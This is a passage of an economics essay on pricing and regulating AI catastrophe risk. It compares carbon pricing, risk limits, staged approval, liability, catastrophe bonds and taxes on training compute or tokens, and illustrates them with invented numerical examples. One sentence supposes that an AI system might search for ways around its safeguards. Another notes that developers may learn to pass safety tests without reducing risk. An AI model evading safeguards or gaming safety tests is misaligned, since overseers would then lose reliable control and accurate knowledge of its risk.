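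Noah Kaufman and co-authors turned this into a procedure in 2020, called "near-term to net zero". A government picks a date for reaching net-zero emissions and a path to it. Analysts then use an energy model to find the carbon price that would keep the country on that path for the next decade or so, given its other climate policies, and they repeat the exercise as technology changes. They don't estimate a price for 2050, because nobody knows what clean technology will cost by then. For a 2050 target in the United States, Kaufman and co-authors obtained prices of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030. EPA's damage-based values for 2030 run from $219 to $238, so a target-consistent price isn't necessarily stricter than a damage-based one.

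### A limit of 4 in 10,000

An AI version would start from a limit on the yearly probability of catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose the risk without regulation is 10 in 10,000 a year and society decides to tolerate 4 in 10,000. Three safety measures are available, and each lowers the yearly risk by 3 in 10,000.

| Safety measure | Yearly cost per 1 in 10,000 removed | Risk left afterwards | Total yearly cost so far |
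|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $1 billion | 7 in 10,000 | $3 billion |
| Middle | $5 billion | 4 in 10,000 | $18 billion |
| Dearest | $20 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $78 billion |

The cheapest and middle measures are enough to meet the risk limit. The government can get developers to adopt both, without estimating what a catastrophe would cost, by charging them just over $5 billion a year for each 1 in 10,000 of risk they create. At that rate, the middle measure costs a developer less than the charge it avoids, but the most expensive measure costs more.

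The limit still implies a value for the loss from a catastrophe. Stopping at 4 in 10,000 makes sense on cost-benefit grounds only if removing another 1 in 10,000 is worth more than $5 billion and less than $20 billion. The loss must then be between $50 trillion and $200 trillion, or 5 million to 20 million deaths at $10 million a life. If the catastrophe would kill 80 million people, removing 1 in 10,000 is worth $80 billion, and society should buy all three measures. Newbery made the same point about the earlier British carbon price, that the choice of target depends on how society values the damage.

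Supporters of a limit can answer that people may object to being exposed to a lethal risk, whatever it would cost developers to remove it. A limit can also win agreement from people with different ethical views. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* is motivated by deep uncertainty combined with ethical disagreement. Under those conditions, a policy that is good enough by many standards may be easier to defend than one that is optimal by a single standard. I find this a convincing reason to have some limit, but it gives no reason to choose 4 in 10,000 over 1 or 8 in 10,000.

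The price also depends on the risk before regulation, which the example assumed. If that risk is 12 in 10,000, the two cheaper measures reduce it to 6 in 10,000, and the price has to rise above $20 billion. If it is 7 in 10,000, a price just over $1 billion is enough. Setting a target-consistent price therefore doesn't require valuing the loss, but it still requires estimating the probability, which is the less certain of the two for AI.

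Climate policy avoids this problem by turning its limit into something people can measure. Governments chose a temperature goal, scientists converted it into a quantity of emissions, and inspectors can measure those emissions in tonnes. For AI, the limit is itself a probability. If the true risk is 4 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99.6 percent, and if it is 10 in 10,000, the chance is 99.0 percent. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether developers were complying.

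Another gap is that nobody knows how much catastrophe risk each safety measure removes. British officials could look up what loft insulation or a wind farm costs and how many tonnes of emissions it saves, but an AI developer knows only what it spends on testing or security. The measures also overlap. If each one removes 30 percent of the remaining risk, instead of a fixed 3 in 10,000, the two cheaper measures reduce the risk from 10 to 4.9 in 10,000, which is still above the limit.

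### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in other industries use numerical risk limits, and they had to justify them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. Under one of them, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, or about 5 in 10 million a year. For everyday use, the agency's staff turned the goals into engineering benchmarks, including a chance of serious damage to the reactor core of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor.

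By the same reasoning, 4 in 10,000 looks lax for AI. If the catastrophe is human extinction, everyone faces that risk, which is 800 times the nuclear goal. If the event would kill 1 percent of humanity, each person's risk is 4 in a million, still eight times the goal. Individual risk also leaves out much of what is at stake when so many people die together. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion for large accidents, and proposed treating one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The AI limit in the example would allow a far deadlier event at twice that frequency.

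Aviation regulators derived their limit from the accident record. Large aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could cause a catastrophe, and limited the chance of each to one in a billion per flight hour.

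Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. This works because parts wear out at fairly steady rates and backups can be kept separate. An AI catastrophe might involve a person or an AI system looking for a way around the safeguards, and then the failures would not be independent.

The calculations can be too optimistic even when the parts are measurable. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had five severe core accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is crude, since the reactors differ widely in design and most were never subject to that benchmark. But nuclear regulators could at least learn from accidents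 that a limit was being missed, which a regulator of extinction risk could not do.

### Limits for AI in 2025 and 2026

Most proposals for AI have not set a numerical risk limit. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one. His model was the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled that the first atomic test went ahead after calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than three in a million. Applied to AI, that limit would be more than a hundred times stricter than 4 in 10,000. However, Compton's colleagues could calculate the relevant reactions from known physics.

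The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also published in 2025, requires companies that sign it to define in advance which risks they will accept. Companies set the levels of acceptable risk themselves, and can define them by what a model can do instead of by a probability. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had recommended a similar compromise, in which companies set explicit risk limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds, such as whether a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Companies would then base day-to-day decisions mainly on the thresholds, because risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough.

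Inspectors can test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, much as they can measure tonnes of carbon. But a threshold is hard to turn into a price, because a model either crosses it or doesn't, which leaves no unit of danger to charge for.

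## The case against relying on a tax

Some economists think it would be better for a government to decide directly whether to allow an AI model than to tax it, even if officials had a good estimate of the harm. Their main reason is that a developer's response to a tax can depend on how dangerous the developer believes the model is, which a regulator can't observe.

### Developers who expect things to go well

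Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer that can sell a new AI algorithm over two periods. In the first, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can use the test results to decide whether to release the algorithm fully or withdraw it. Harm to other people grows with the number of users. The developer is at least as optimistic as society about that harm, but the regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is.

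A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong. Suppose every household would pay $100 per period for the algorithm. The regulator thinks each user is equally likely to cause others no harm or $300 of harm, so it expects $150 of harm per user. The developer thinks the chance of harm is only 10 percent, so it expects $30.

A tax on realised harm works like legal liability. The developer expects to pay $30 in tax on each $100 sale, so it releases the algorithm to everyone, even though the regulator expects a net loss of $50 per user. The tax would lead to the right decision if the developer and regulator had the same beliefs about the harm.

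The regulator could instead charge the expected harm of $150 per user in advance, whatever happens later. The developer's optimism would not affect its tax bill, and the developer wouldn't release the algorithm to everyone straight away. It may still accept a loss of $50 on each test user to learn whether the algorithm is safe enough to sell later. The regulator sees a 50 percent chance of a good result and the developer sees 90 percent, so the developer values the test almost twice as highly. Suppose the chance of learning the answer is the square root of the share of households in the test, and both periods matter equally. Under the model's formulas, the regulator would want to test on 25 percent of households, but the developer would choose 81 percent.

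A tax of $190 per test user would correct this developer's choice, but the right tax for a developer who shared the regulator's beliefs would be $150. The regulator can't set each developer's rate by asking what they believe, because they would all claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate. With a single rate, some developers test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that Pigouvian taxes fail, but in their model a tax charged in advance gets only the size of the test wrong. It can still produce the right decision about full release in the second period. The regulator charges nothing if the benefits exceed the expected harm, and takes all the revenue if they don't.

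### A test, then a decision

Their alternative has two stages. In the first, the regulator allows full release at once if it expects little harm, and otherwise limits the number of test users. In the second, it uses the test results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. In the example, the limit would be 25 percent of households. Because the developer bears little of the harm, it sells as many licences as the limit allows whatever it believes, so the regulator doesn't need to know its beliefs.

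Financial regulators already do something similar with "sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, in which the company restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the model's risks.

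The model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If developers are right and the regulator overestimates the risk, the two-stage policy keeps good products off the market. A tax based on the regulator's estimate would do the same.

Testing on users is also better at finding common harms than rare ones. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe. A test with 10,000 users would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the danger, and only because the catastrophe had happened. Red-teaming, in which experts look for ways to make an AI model do harm, suits such risks better. Guerreiro and colleagues discuss red-teaming but leave it out of their economic model for simplicity.

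The assumption that matters most for AI is that the developer can reverse an early release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been published or stolen. When release is irreversible, the two-stage policy becomes a single decision, and the regulator allows the algorithm if its benefits at least equal the expected harm. Nobody runs a test to inform a later decision, so the problem of oversized tests disappears, and a tax charged in advance works as well as an approval. The argument against such a tax is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that would be hardest to undo. The objection to charging developers only after the harm still applies.

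### A model in which the tax works

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) reaches a result more favourable to taxes. In its model, two new technologies compete, and either may turn out to be harmful. Firms choose which one to use, and scientists choose which one to improve. A tax set in advance at the expected harm leads both groups to the best choices, as long as scientists don't crowd into the leading technology for unrelated reasons.

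The two results differ mainly because everyone in Gans's model agrees on the probability of harm. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that taxes work when beliefs are shared, so the papers don't contradict each other. Timing also matters, because Gans's tax applies in the final period, when nobody is still testing to inform a later decision. Guerreiro and colleagues find that an advance tax works then too.

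Gans then makes the setting more realistic by assuming that regulators can tax only technologies already known to be harmful, and that nobody can pay more in damages than the technology earns. Under these limits, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst.

Bans rank poorly partly because a harmful technology can improve enough to be worth using. A technology that does $1.50 of harm isn't worth using while its benefit is $1, but it is once research has raised the benefit to $2. A ban would remove the reason to do that research. The ranking depends on the harm falling between these two benefits. Gans says the case for a ban grows stronger if the harm exceeds even the improved technology's benefit. The harm from an AI catastrophe that killed millions of people would almost certainly exceed it, so the ranking is little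 help in deciding how to prevent one.

Some kinds of price can still work when people disagree. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) design payments that depend on how far a firm's action departs from the market average and on outcomes that everyone can observe. They show that such payments can be efficient without anyone disclosing private information. It is hard to see how this would work for extinction, since nobody would be left to observe the outcome or collect the payments.

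### Waiting for good news

Irreversible harm can also be a reason to delay. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the industries already using the new technology can't switch back.

In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance, which falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. After a disaster, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output every year.

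The best plan introduces the new technology in the least dangerous industries first and takes decades to reach the rest. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. At 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. The best plan is slower when growth is faster because the damage grows along with the technology. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

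This is a case for delay, but it isn't a case against taxes. In the model, the right yearly tax on an industry that uses the technology is

tax = μ × λ × η × h × Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The harm to outsiders is h times the industry's output, Q. ρ is the discount rate, and g is the technology's growth rate. If the discount rate is 4 percent, as in the example, and the harm to outsiders would be three times the industry's output, the first year's tax is 107 percent of output when the technology grows at 2.6 percent and 750 percent when it grows at 3.8 percent. No firm would pay either tax, so both would delay adoption as effectively as a ban.

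The tax has to vary between industries, however. Under a single rate, the industries whose own firms have the least to lose adopt first, even if they would do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. The government can correct the order of adoption by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining such a ban with a tax generally does better than either alone.

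They assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In Gans's main model, people discover harm only through use. If the dangers of AI appear only in use, people would learn nothing about them from forty years without AI.

### Prices, quantities and cliffs

Martin Weitzman set out a different reason to prefer limits in 1974, before his work on climate catastrophes. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result with a tax or a limit on quantity. In practice, the regulator doesn't know exactly how much an activity is worth to the companies doing it, so a tax fixes the cost of one more unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a limit fixes the quantity but leaves that cost uncertain.

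Suppose a regulator expects the best number of large training runs to be ten a year. The tenth run is worth $100 million to its developer and imposes $100 million of expected harm on everyone else. Each run is worth $5 million less than the one before. But every run is equally likely to be worth $20 million more or $20 million less than the regulator expected. Under a tax of $100 million a run, developers will carry out either 14 runs or 6. Under a limit of ten, they will carry out ten either way.

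Which mistake costs more depends on how steeply the harm rises from one run to the next:

| Rise in expected harm with each run | Average loss from using a tax | Average loss from using a limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.3 million | $33 million |
| $20 million | $128 million | $8 million |

The losses are relative to what a fully informed regulator would achieve. In general, the advantage of the tax is

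σ² × (c − d) / (2c²)

where c is how fast the value of a run falls, d is how fast its harm rises, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about demand. The tax is better if c is larger than d, and the limit is better if d is larger.

One year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so the harm per tonne barely changes within a year, which favours a carbon price over a limit on emissions. AI would be different if danger rose sharply beyond some level of capability. If the twelfth run would cause a catastrophe, a limit of ten runs would prevent it, but the tax would leave an even chance that the twelfth run takes place.

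This argument holds only if the regulator has some idea where the line is. If it is equally likely to be at any of the next thousand runs, each run adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Expected harm per run is then constant, and Weitzman's rule favours a price. But with a loss of $800 trillion, the price would be $800 billion a run, and the tax would stop development. A limit also requires a unit to count, and training runs are a crude one because some may be far more dangerous than others.

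### When the developer can't pay

Liability can put a price on risk without any official figure. Developers who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it, and courts need to value the harm only after it happens. This fails for a catastrophe because the damages would far exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets carries out the training run from the earlier example, which adds one in a million to the chance of an $800 trillion loss. The expected harm is $800 million, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected payment is only $500,000.

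Guerreiro and colleagues find that limited liability undermines a tax on realised harm even when developers and society agree about the risk. A tax charged in advance works better, although developers who can't pay it in full still run tests that are too large. Limited liability doesn't affect testing followed by approval, because that approach doesn't rely on anyone's ability to pay.

Gabriel Weil's remedy is to collect the money earlier. Some accidents are small enough for a developer to pay for but could easily have been much worse. In those cases, Weil would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, to charge the developer for the uninsurable risk it took. For the developer to face the full expected cost, the sum has to be

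punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm / chance of a payable accident

If the training run above also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that exposes the same danger, the damages for that accident should be $8 billion, so that the developer expects to pay $800 million, which equals the expected harm. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to be $800 billion, and the developer couldn't pay them. If no smaller accident would come before the catastrophe, the developer never pays.

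The court has to estimate two probabilities, and doubling the assumed chance of catastrophe doubles the damages. The court may learn something from a smaller accident about how the system fails, but not how often a similar failure would kill millions of people.

Punitive damages also don't solve the problem of optimism, because a developer that expects no accidents will ignore them. Compulsory insurance helps somewhat. An insurer charges a premium in advance based on its own estimate of the risk, so the developer can't act on a more optimistic one. But an insurer has no reason to charge for losses above the policy's limit, which would be far below $800 trillion.

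### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adding cover through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund that holds safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the fund helps pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable technical failure, or total losses across the industry.

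The proposal sets the price with a simple formula:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

The expected loss is the share of the fund that investors can expect to lose in a year, which AI Frontiers assumes is 2 percent. It also assumes a risk multiple of 4 to 6, because investors demand higher returns for risks they understand poorly. The coupon is then 10 to 14 percent of the fund. Each developer would also pay a surcharge, which would be lower for those that score better on an independent index of safety practices.

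If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year in coupons, the payments would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. At $10 million a life, $500 million would cover 50 deaths. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same value per life, that would cover up to 500 deaths.

The 2 percent is an assumption, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that the true probability is highly uncertain. At 0.2 percent, the coupon would be a tenth as large. Trading could improve on the first guess, because investors who thought the risk was higher would refuse to buy at the original price. But investors lose the same amount whether the disaster costs $500 million or ends civilisation, so the price of the bond would contain almost no information about how likely the worst outcomes are. The safety surcharge could still make those outcomes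 less likely if the practices that prevent smaller disasters also prevent larger ones.

*(Private)-Retroactive Carbon Pricing* (Bengio, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related scheme in which governments would revise the charge on past emissions as evidence of the damage comes in. Polluters could pay insurers to take on the later adjustments, which would reward insurers for forecasting climate damage well. This suits a harm that builds up over decades, with new measurements every year. For an AI catastrophe, there might be no evidence for revising the charge until it was too late to collect.

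### The price inside an approval

Supporters of an official figure can reply that approving an algorithm implies a value for the loss, just as setting a risk limit does. In the two-stage policy, the regulator must value the expected harm to compare it with an algorithm's benefits. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a tax that exactly reproduces their policy by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the approved number of users.

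Leaving the price unstated makes inconsistent decisions harder to notice. Suppose a regulator approves a model that brings $10 billion in benefits and adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe. That decision makes sense only if the catastrophe would cost no more than $1 quadrillion. If the regulator then rejects a second model with the same benefits and a tenth of the added risk, it is valuing the same catastrophe at $10 quadrillion or more. With a published value for the loss, the developer of the second model could point to the mistake.

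This reply is convincing but incomplete. The arguments against a tax are not arguments against having a figure, and US agencies used the social cost of carbon for years to judge regulations without charging anyone a carbon tax. An approval office could use an AI figure in the same way. But for the two models, someone first had to work out that one added 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe and the other 1 in a million.

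## What one more unit of AI development adds to the risk

To charge a power company for climate damage, a regulator only needs to know how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits. To charge AI developers the same way, a regulator would first have to choose something to count. The choice matters because nothing countable in AI has a stable relation to the chance of catastrophe.

### Why tonnes add up

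Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and stays there for a long time, so a tonne does nearly the same harm whoever emits it and whichever month they emit it. Warming is also nearly proportional to total emissions, so the second trillion tonnes warms the planet about as much as the first. In 2021 the IPCC estimated this warming at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes.

These properties let a regulator treat total emissions as the sum of emissions from each source. If ten power stations each emit a million tonnes, the atmosphere gains ten million. If one shuts down and the others emit as much as before, it gains nine million.

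AI development also leaves things behind, including chips, published methods and released model weights. Governments can count chips, but chips become obsolete within years, and the danger depends on what people run on them. For example, a chip used to forecast the weather adds nothing to the risk of a pandemic. Chips are more like furnaces, whose emissions depend on how people use them, than like the carbon dioxide already in the air.

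Published methods are more like carbon dioxide, because they spread everywhere and don't wear out. But publishing the same method twice adds no further risk, and safety methods spread in the same way and reduce the danger. Released model weights are the closest match to carbon dioxide, since nobody can recall them, but the danger from an old model can still shrink as defenders fix the weaknesses it could exploit, or grow if someone finds a better way to use it.

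Much of the danger depends on the most capable model that a malicious or careless person can get hold of, rather than on the combined capability of all models. If one model can take an attacker through nine of the ten steps to a weapon, a second model that covers the same nine steps doesn't help with the tenth. Some of the danger adds up, since each extra developer is another target for thieves and each extra user is another possible attacker. A uniform price per unit of development could work for the risks that add up, but it fits the rest badly.

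### What each unit would charge for

The table shows what three hypothetical projects would owe this year under five possible units. In the first, a laboratory trains the most capable model in the world and uses it only in-house. In the second, a company sells access to a two-year-old model to 100 million people. In the third, a small team trains a modest model on virology data and publishes the weights.

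| Unit | In-house frontier model | Popular older model | Small virology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Large charge | Nothing | Tiny charge |
| Tokens sold | Nothing | Large charge | Nothing |
| Model releases | Nothing | Nothing | One charge |
| Measured dangerous capability | Large charge | Small charge | Large charge, if the tests cover virology |
| Months by which the frontier advances | Large charge | Nothing | Large charge, if the model leads in virology |

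Training operations are relatively easy to audit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used them as a rough guide to capability and risk. But developers keep learning to do more with fewer operations. Irwin and colleagues describe a model that writes the code for a website and, after some improvements, produces the same code with half the operations. The bill from a tax per operation would halve, although the product was the same. The bill would also halve if a developer found a way to reach a dangerous capability with half the operations, and the danger might even increase, because more groups could afford to develop it.

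A carbon tax is meant to encourage efficiency, since a company that learns to make steel with half the carbon halves the harm. Efficiency can have the opposite effect in AI development, where learning to build a dangerous model with half the operations makes that model cheaper to build.

The permit scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade* shows how much depends on the harm a unit was designed for. The scheme is meant to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete. Each company receives free permits for electrical power according to the formula

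permits = operations × benchmark × adjustment

where the benchmark is the power an operation should need. A company that needs only half the benchmark can run twice as many operations on its permits, or sell the spare ones. That is a sensible way to reward clean computing. In the paper's model, companies do use fewer operations overall, because each one uses up a permit they could have sold. (With one simple choice of numbers, the drop is 29 percent.) But the scheme covers only the operations used to serve customers. It leaves training uncapped, on the grounds that a cap there would be harsh and would hold back research, so it wouldn't restrain the activity that creates new dangerous capabilities.

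Taxing all operations at one rate would cover training but also charge heavily for ordinary use. By the paper's figures, answering 2.5 billion prompts a day takes about 7 × 10^26 operations a year, and training a leading model takes 10^27. At the earlier example's rate of $0.80 per 10^18 operations, the tax would be almost $600 million for a year of answering prompts and $800 million for the training run.

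Sammet and Wale propose a tax that is aimed at the risk itself. They want to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence by charging developers in proportion to

number of parameters × bytes of training data

where the parameters are the model's weights. Training operations grow roughly in line with this product, so the proposal is close to a tax on training operations. A tax on data alone would hit harmless projects such as counting the most common words on the internet. Multiplying by parameters spares them, and also spares small medical models. It would spare the small virology model too, which is a serious gap.

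Sammet and Wale try to close the obvious loopholes. Developers couldn't reduce their tax by training in many small steps, because the formula also counts data from earlier steps. They also couldn't change one parameter and call the result a new model. The tax rises in proportion to model size, because a tax that rose steeply at some supposedly dangerous size would be fragile. If a new method reached the same capability with half the parameters, a proportional tax of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion, but a steeply rising one might fall by a factor of a million. However, the proposal doesn't link the tax rate to the harm. In their worked example, they choose a tax of $1 billion for ChatGPT, about 200 times the cost of a training run, and then calculate the rate that would produce it.

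Many AI companies bill customers by the token, a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that would add a percentage to that bill. They designed it to replace revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers, and to give a share to countries that use AI but have no leading AI companies. Taxing sales makes sense for both purposes. Sales are also a rough guide to misuse, since more customers means more possible attackers.

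However, a tax on tokens doesn't cover training, as Faivre and Cen note, or a developer's use of its own model. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt sales to other businesses. The tax would be hard to enforce even on the sales it covers. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, so a company could report the lowest count. It could also leave out the hidden tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues say that auditors can't yet catch this reliably without access to the model's inner workings. Customers could avoid the tax by running an open model on their own machines.

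A charge per release would apply when outsiders gain access to a model, and published weights cannot be recalled after that. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and a developer can lose control of one during testing. Developers could also avoid some charges by combining several improvements into one release, describing a new model as an update, or keeping their best model in-house and using it to build the next one.

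Measured dangerous capability is closest to what a regulator wants to price. Testers can check how much a model helps with a cyberattack or with growing a virus, regardless of how many operations went into training it. But the tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and the results don't convert into probabilities. A rise from 40 to 50 percent on a virology test might matter much less than a rise from 80 to 90 percent. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for models that score well on safety tests, and warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk much. Letting developers run the tests themselves creates a worse incentive, because they can lower their tax by looking less carefully for danger.

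The last unit, months by which the frontier advances, measures how much sooner the world gets a capability because of one developer. It doesn't depend on how efficient the training was, and it gives the most weight to the first model to reach a capability. But nobody can observe when a rival would otherwise have reached it. A developer could lower its bill by telling the regulator that its rivals were only weeks behind, even if it told its investors that they were much further behind.

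### The leader and the follower

Suppose two developers build equally capable models, one after the other. The first adds 10 in a million to the chance of the $800 trillion catastrophe from the earlier example. The second adds only 1 in a million, because the capability already exists and the main change is one more place from which someone could steal it. Each added chance of 1 in a million is an expected loss of $800 million.

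| | Added risk | Harm to others | Uniform charge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 in a million | $8 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.6 billion too low |
| Follower | 1 in a million | $0.8 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.6 billion too high |

The uniform charge recovers the total harm of $8.8 billion, but it can lead both developers to the wrong decision. If the leader expects to gain $6 billion from its model, it will pay the charge and go ahead, although the harm exceeds the gain. If the follower expects to gain $2 billion, it will give up a model that is worth building. Both models use the same number of operations, so counting operations more accurately wouldn't help.

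A regulator could instead charge only for models that go beyond the best existing one. Every developer would then prefer to be second, which might slow the race. That could be good, but the charge would also reward developers for waiting until someone else had paid and then copying the methods. And the regulator would have to decide who was first when two laboratories finished in the same week.

### A rival three months behind

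The $8 billion charge assumes that the leader is responsible for all the danger from the new capability. The leader could reply that its rival would have reached the same capability three months later anyway.

Suppose that the capability, once it exists, adds 4 in a million to the chance of catastrophe each year. Over ten years that is about 40 in a million, or $32 billion of harm. If the leader had held back, the world would have avoided only the first three months of that risk, which is 1 in a million, or $800 million of harm. The rival adds nothing to this part of the danger, because the capability already exists when it arrives. Charging each developer for its marginal contribution would therefore raise $800 million in total, although the two could have avoided $32 billion of harm by both holding back.

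This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes, and a marginal charge would build it into the tax rule. Ten power stations don't create this problem, because shutting one down removes its emissions from the total.

A government can do better by pricing a decision that covers both developers. A rule that delayed both by a year would reduce the risk by 4 in a million, worth $3.2 billion, which is four times the sum of their separate contributions. But if the rival is in a country where the rule doesn't apply, delaying the domestic leader by a year still gains only three months. The marginal cost of the same training run can therefore be $800 million or several times that, depending on who else would stop. Carbon pricing has a milder version of this problem when factories move abroad to escape a tax.

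Three months may also be too low for the leader. A successful model shows rivals that something is possible, attracts investment and gives them outputs to learn from. If the rival would have needed two years without that help, the leader has added two years of danger.

All these figures assume that the capability stays equally dangerous for as long as it exists. If the leader also brings forward the defences that eventually make the capability safe, the dangerous period starts and ends three months earlier, and the leader may have added no risk or even reduced it.

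### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show how this could happen. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss, depends only on the level of technology. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over all future years. Moving through the levels faster means spending less time at each one, so each adds less to X.

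The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage of technology | Yearly risk | Years at normal speed | Contribution to X | Years at double speed | Contribution to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous | 1% | 30 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Safe | 0 | All later years | 0 | All later years | 0 |

Doubling the normal speed lowers X from 0.32 to 0.16 and raises the chance of survival from 73 to 85 percent. People living through the faster development might well think it was a mistake, because between years 10 and 20 they face ten times the yearly risk they would have faced at normal speed.

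Stopping AI development at the present stage means a risk of 0.1 percent a year forever, which makes a catastrophe certain eventually. But stopping would take 320 years to build up as much risk as the normal path, so it is the safer choice for anyone who looks less than three centuries ahead.

The model needs a reason to expect a safe stage at all, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in wealth. They let a planner divide potential output between consumption and safety, with

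yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share they do consume. Take α to be 1 and β to be 2. If technology doubles and people put the whole gain into safety, x halves, so the risk is multiplied by 2 and then by a quarter. It ends up half as large, with nobody consuming less than before. As in Jones's work, richer people put more weight on survival, so the planner moves more output into safety as technology advances. The yearly risk rises at first and later falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. It falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1.

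In their main example, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so the marginal cost of progress is negative, and under Pigou's rule it would be subsidized. But the jump adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk in the first fifteen years and the gain comes later, so an analyst who counted only those fifteen years would recommend a tax.

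### Whether this applies to frontier AI

The result requires all technologies, including protective ones, to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable while everything else accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival falls from positive to zero. One more frontier training run is closer to the counterexample, because it advances AI but doesn't directly advance vaccine factories, safety laws or international agreements. AI that speeds up research in general would help with some of these, though a factory or a treaty would still take time.

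The effect of faster development also depends on the source of the danger. Having a dangerous technology creates what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, and developing a new one creates transition risk. Gan's model of an AI laboratory includes both. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so the total is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0, the total halves. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a separate risk that doesn't depend on when it is developed, and speed makes no difference. If rushed developers make enough extra mistakes that ζ is 2, the total doubles.

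Faster development can be less risky than this suggests if the planner responds well. With the main example's settings, once the planner has started to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk unless ζ is above 5. This result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the result doesn't hold for equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

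When both kinds of risk are present, there is a safest speed. Suppose getting through the next stage of technology carries a state risk of 1 percent divided by the speed and a transition risk of 0.25 percent multiplied by the speed.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
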